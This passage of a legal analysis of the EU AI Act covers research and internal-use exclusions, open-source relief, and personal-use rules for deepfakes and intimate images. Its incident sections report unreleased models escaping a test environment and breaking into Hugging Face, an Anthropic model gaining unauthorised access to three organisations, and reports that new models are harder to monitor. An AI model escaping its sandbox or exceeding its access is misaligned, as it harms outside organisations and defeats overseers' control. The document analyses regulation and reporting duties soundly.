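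Recital 97 of the EU AI Act also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties that apply to them. According to Bird & Bird, the Commission's guidelines similarly treat internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company could dispute whether a model that helps to build next year's product is essential for providing it.

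This argument's weak point is its reliance on a recital. Pistillo rejects Recital 109 where it would widen an exclusion beyond the text of Article 2(6), yet he relies on Recital 97 to extend the duties on models. He can answer that courts may use a recital to clarify an unclear article. A company would reply that the Act already defines "placing on the market", and that the definition requires supply on the EU market.

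Both research exclusions limit the argument further. Article 2(6) would exempt an in-house system built solely for scientific research, but not one that also improves the company's products. Article 2(8) would exempt work done before deployment, which, according to Apollo Research's summary of the memorandum, can be internal or external. The exclusion would therefore end when employees began using a system for real work, even if the company was still testing it. That moment may be hard to identify if the company runs safety tests on a model and uses it to write code on the same day.

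### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Lawyers and policy experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office under the rules for models with systemic risk.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to models already on the market. He regards this gap as structural, since companies carry out their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

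In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. She points to OpenAI's technical report, which found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. If employees had already been using that model for other work, Pistillo's reading would support her, because OpenAI would have deployed it before the incident. If OpenAI had only been testing it, Küsters would have the better argument.

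*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, so the disagreement matters more for the next company that has an incident, which may prefer not to report it.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether an escape from a closed test counts as such testing. The models did affect real systems. However, the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not describe an escape well.

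A company that eventually releases a model may also have to answer for how it tested the model beforehand. Pistillo notes that, under the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, providers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. This argument does not cover models that are never released.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called on the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex (2026) that the Act would need updating if the exclusion was that broad. The Commission replied that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky said this was not enough for legal certainty. The Commission's answer also blurs the distinction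 between testing and other internal use, which matters most under Article 2(8), since a company can test a model without yet using it for anything else.

### The AI Office's requests and the missing guidelines

MLex reported that by early September 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, its first regulatory step under the Act. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

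Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

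In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information in late November.

The investigation may end without settling what Article 2(8) covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in the EU, so the AI Office can examine how they manage risk without first deciding whether the Act covers unreleased models. It is also disputed whether the Office can restrict a model's access to the European market. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex that it cannot and that its strongest power is to impose fines, but an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes,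 lists market removal among the available steps.

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty with guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Wernick and Meding report that it recognised the need for them, mainly because of medical research, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in late 2025. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (European Commission, January 2026) again mentioned requests to clarify the research exclusions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May, according to William Fry, but appears not to have published even a draft on the research exclusions by early December. Guidelines written for medical researchers could help the university team plan its hospital pilot, but they might not clarify when an AI company moves from testing a model to using it.

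## Open-source AI and personal use

A developer who releases a model can no longer rely on the EU AI Act's exclusion for testing, but may have fewer obligations under the Act if the release is open source. People who use AI systems for personal, non-professional purposes have no obligations as deployers.

### Three separate reliefs for open source

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency duties). The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". The Act places almost no obligations on systems outside those categories anyway, so the exclusion makes little difference to an open-source spam filter, and none to an open-source chatbot or image generator, which Article 50 covers.

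An open-source provider who decides that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk could argue that the exclusion then puts the system outside the Act. If so, the provider would not have the usual duty to document the decision and register the system. A court may well reject this argument, because accepting it would leave regulators with no assessment to check.

The exemptions for open general-purpose models are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of an open model does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build systems on the model. A provider based outside the EU also does not need to appoint a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy, which includes respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish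 a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer handled copyright. None of the exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. Anyone who publishes a tool or component under an open licence is exempt, though *Recital 89* encourages them to publish model cards, short descriptions of a model and its limits. The European Parliament and Council reworded Article 25(4) in 2026 and added a fine for breaching it, but kept the exemption.

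The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Article 53(2) frees the developer of an open model from writing documentation for system builders, yet Article 25(4), read literally, requires a written agreement with every builder who puts the model in a high-risk system, including builders the developer has never heard of. The developer could argue that posting weights for anyone to download is not "supplying" them to a particular company, but the text does not settle the point.

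### What counts as free and open source

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under Recital 102, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reprints, it may require users to credit the original provider and to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. The European Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
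- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- a requirement to get another licence above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Safety restrictions are harder to judge. The Commission writes that a licence should allow use with no restrictions except those on attribution and onward distribution. However, it also accepts terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on using the model to design weapons would probably meet these conditions, but a long list of forbidden uses might not.

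The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use includes the model's capabilities and limitations, the inputs it takes, and the technical means for building it into a system.

Finally, the developer must not monetise the model. Monetising includes charging for access, offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid advertising, and giving it free to academics while businesses pay. It doesn't include optional paid support or transactions between microenterprises (broadly, firms with fewer than ten staff). *Recital 103* lists technical support among the ways of monetising a component, so the Commission's guidelines are more generous on that point. They are stricter about personal data, because the recital lets developers use it to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, while the Commission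 accepts only security.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model with 10^24 floating-point operations and publishes everything required under a permissive licence. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that could only transcribe speech would not be general-purpose, whatever its training compute. The Lyon model used ten times the general-purpose threshold but only a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, so it gets the open-source relief. A customer who fine-tunes it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

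If an American company releases a model under the same licence after training it with 3 × 10^25 operations, the open-source relief does not apply, because this is three times the systemic-risk threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25, which can be before training starts, because developers plan their computing in advance. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and poses no systemic risk. This argument gets easier as the most advanced models improve, and it is more likely to succeed for a model just over the threshold than for one far above it. Pointing to safeguards won't work, and the company's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agreed, the model would lose its classification and the open-source relief would apply.

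A third developer, also outside the EU, trains its model with 10^24 operations but requires any company with more than 500 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Although this clause affects only a handful of companies, it disqualifies the licence from the open-source exemption, so the developer must provide the full documentation. To reduce its paperwork, it would have to let its largest rivals use the model for free.

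| Duty | Open licence, 10^24 | Open licence, 3 × 10^25 | Licence with user limit, 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
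| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | Yes | No |

The table assumes that each developer places its model on the market, which is uncertain for some university uploads. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that runs a chatbot on its model also has the transparency duties for that chatbot.

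### Is the relief justified?

EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* argues that sharing software, datasets and models lets academics, regulators and the public study bias, safety and security problems. A separate argument for open source is that it helps competition, because a start-up can build on an open model without depending on a large company's prices. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source, but warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques".

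Volunteers have limited time and money for compliance, and when a loose collective releases a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. But the open-source relief depends on the licence, not the developer's means, so multinationals get it too. The 10^23 threshold may help volunteers more. The European Commission changed its proposed figure after finding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

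Critics worry about "open-washing", or calling a model open while withholding what others need to study it or use it freely. The Commission's criteria address restrictive licences, but a developer can still qualify without releasing its datasets or training code. EleutherAI's case for openness includes datasets, so it assumes more openness than a developer needs to qualify. The public summary of training content partly makes up for this, but it does not let anyone repeat the training or inspect individual records. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, also finds that the Act's wording reflects a narrow interpretation of open source.

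A more serious objection is that nobody can recall published weights. The AI Office can order a provider to take a model off the market, but people who have downloaded it still have their copies. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. This usually takes far less than a third of the original compute, the Commission's indicative threshold for becoming a provider, so these users would not normally count as providers. But the Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could treat a dangerous modification differently even if it used little compute.

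Abolishing the open-source exemption would not solve this problem. The model rules do not require providers of closed models below the systemic-risk level to test for dangerous capabilities either. The exemption only frees open developers from documentation duties and the need to appoint a representative, and neither requirement would make it possible to recall a released model.

Open-source developers have the opposite complaint, that the duties return when a model becomes highly capable. This is a weak objection to the duties themselves, because documentation matters most for such models and anyone who can pay for 10^25 operations can afford to write it. Compute is a poor measure of capability, though. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, must count the compute used to generate unpublished training data but not the compute that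 went into the larger model. A distilled model could therefore be very capable, stay under the threshold and keep the relief until the Commission designated it as a systemic risk.

The AI Act's relief for open-source models changes little when open models follow closely behind the best closed ones. Downloadable weights do not always come with a licence that meets the Commission's criteria, and models trained with more than 10^25 operations have the same duties whatever their licence. At the frontier, the relief matters only for models that reach it with less compute. With other frontier models, regulators have little time to learn from a closed model's incidents before people can download something similar.

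### A deepfake in three steps

Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. It adds little, because the definition of a deployer already excludes such use. It also doesn't mention providers. Someone who builds a system and uses it at home puts it into service for their own use, which on a literal reading makes them a provider. This hardly matters for a homemade chatbot. But a homemade camera that reads visitors' emotions would be a high-risk system once the high-risk rules apply. Its builder would then have more duties than someone who bought the same camera, though a regulator would be unlikely to enforce them.

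Suppose Marta uses an online generator to make a realistic video of her friend Luka falling into a fountain, and sends it to four friends. She has no obligations under the Act. If the friends all expect a joke, the video may not even be a deepfake, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* considers whether the intended audience expects the content to be authentic. The company behind the generator must still ensure that its output carries a machine-readable mark.

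Marta then posts the video publicly and two million people watch it. The European Commission still treats this as personal, regardless of the audience's size. Its test is whether she regularly earns money from the activity or is otherwise doing business, trade, occupational or freelance work. The platform isn't a deployer either, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage platforms to preserve the marking. So nobody has a duty under the AI Act to put a visible label on the video.

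That result is tolerable in the fountain example, but it is harder to defend if Luka is a candidate and Marta, an unpaid supporter, posts a fake confession two days before the election. Under the Commission's test, she might still be acting personally. The Commission's reading does not bind courts, however, and a court could decide that trying to sway voters is not "purely" personal. Luka may also have claims under privacy or defamation law.

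Finally, a tourist board hires Marta as a freelancer to make similar videos for an advertising campaign. She is acting professionally, so she is the deployer if she decides how to use the AI. As deployer, she must label the videos clearly when viewers first see them, and cannot rely on the generator's hidden mark. If the videos are obviously satirical, a less intrusive disclosure is enough. If she works under an advertising agency's control, the agency is the deployer. A client that commissions the agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

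The tourist board might instead buy the old fountain video. Marta made it privately, and the board had no authority over how she made it, so perhaps neither has to label it. The better argument for a label is that the European Commission includes a system's outputs when it describes how a deployer uses the system. On that view, selling the video turns Marta's use into a professional one. Otherwise an advertiser could avoid the labelling duty by buying finished deepfakes.

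### Intimate images and private users

The new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent covers use as well as supply. But the European Parliament and Council limited the ban on use to cases where "the deployer" uses a system for the purpose of making such material. A private individual is not a deployer, so the ban, read literally, does not apply to a man at home who makes nude images of a colleague for his own use.

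The Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices support the opposite conclusion, because under them criminal activity does not count as personal. He could therefore count as a deployer and break the ban if making the images is a crime where he lives, but he might not if national law punishes only sharing them. It would be strange for an EU ban to depend on differences between national criminal laws, and the legislators could have avoided this by writing "person" instead of "deployer".

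The duties on providers will matter more for most victims. A general image generator needs reasonable safeguards if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images without significant technical modification. The recitals suggest removing certain training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A company that runs its generator online can also watch for misuse and correct it.

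An open-source developer has less control over a system after releasing it. The recitals allow for this by calling only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system, with open-source release as an example. The developer must still build in safeguards before release. A developer who publishes only weights could also argue that the ban covers systems and not models.

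Suppose the developer complied, but a user at home then retrained the generator to remove its safeguards. If the retraining required significant technical modification, the developer has probably not broken the ban, and the user may not be a deployer. The victim would have to rely on criminal law and on national remedies for violations of privacy, dignity and the right to one's image, all of which the amendment leaves in place.
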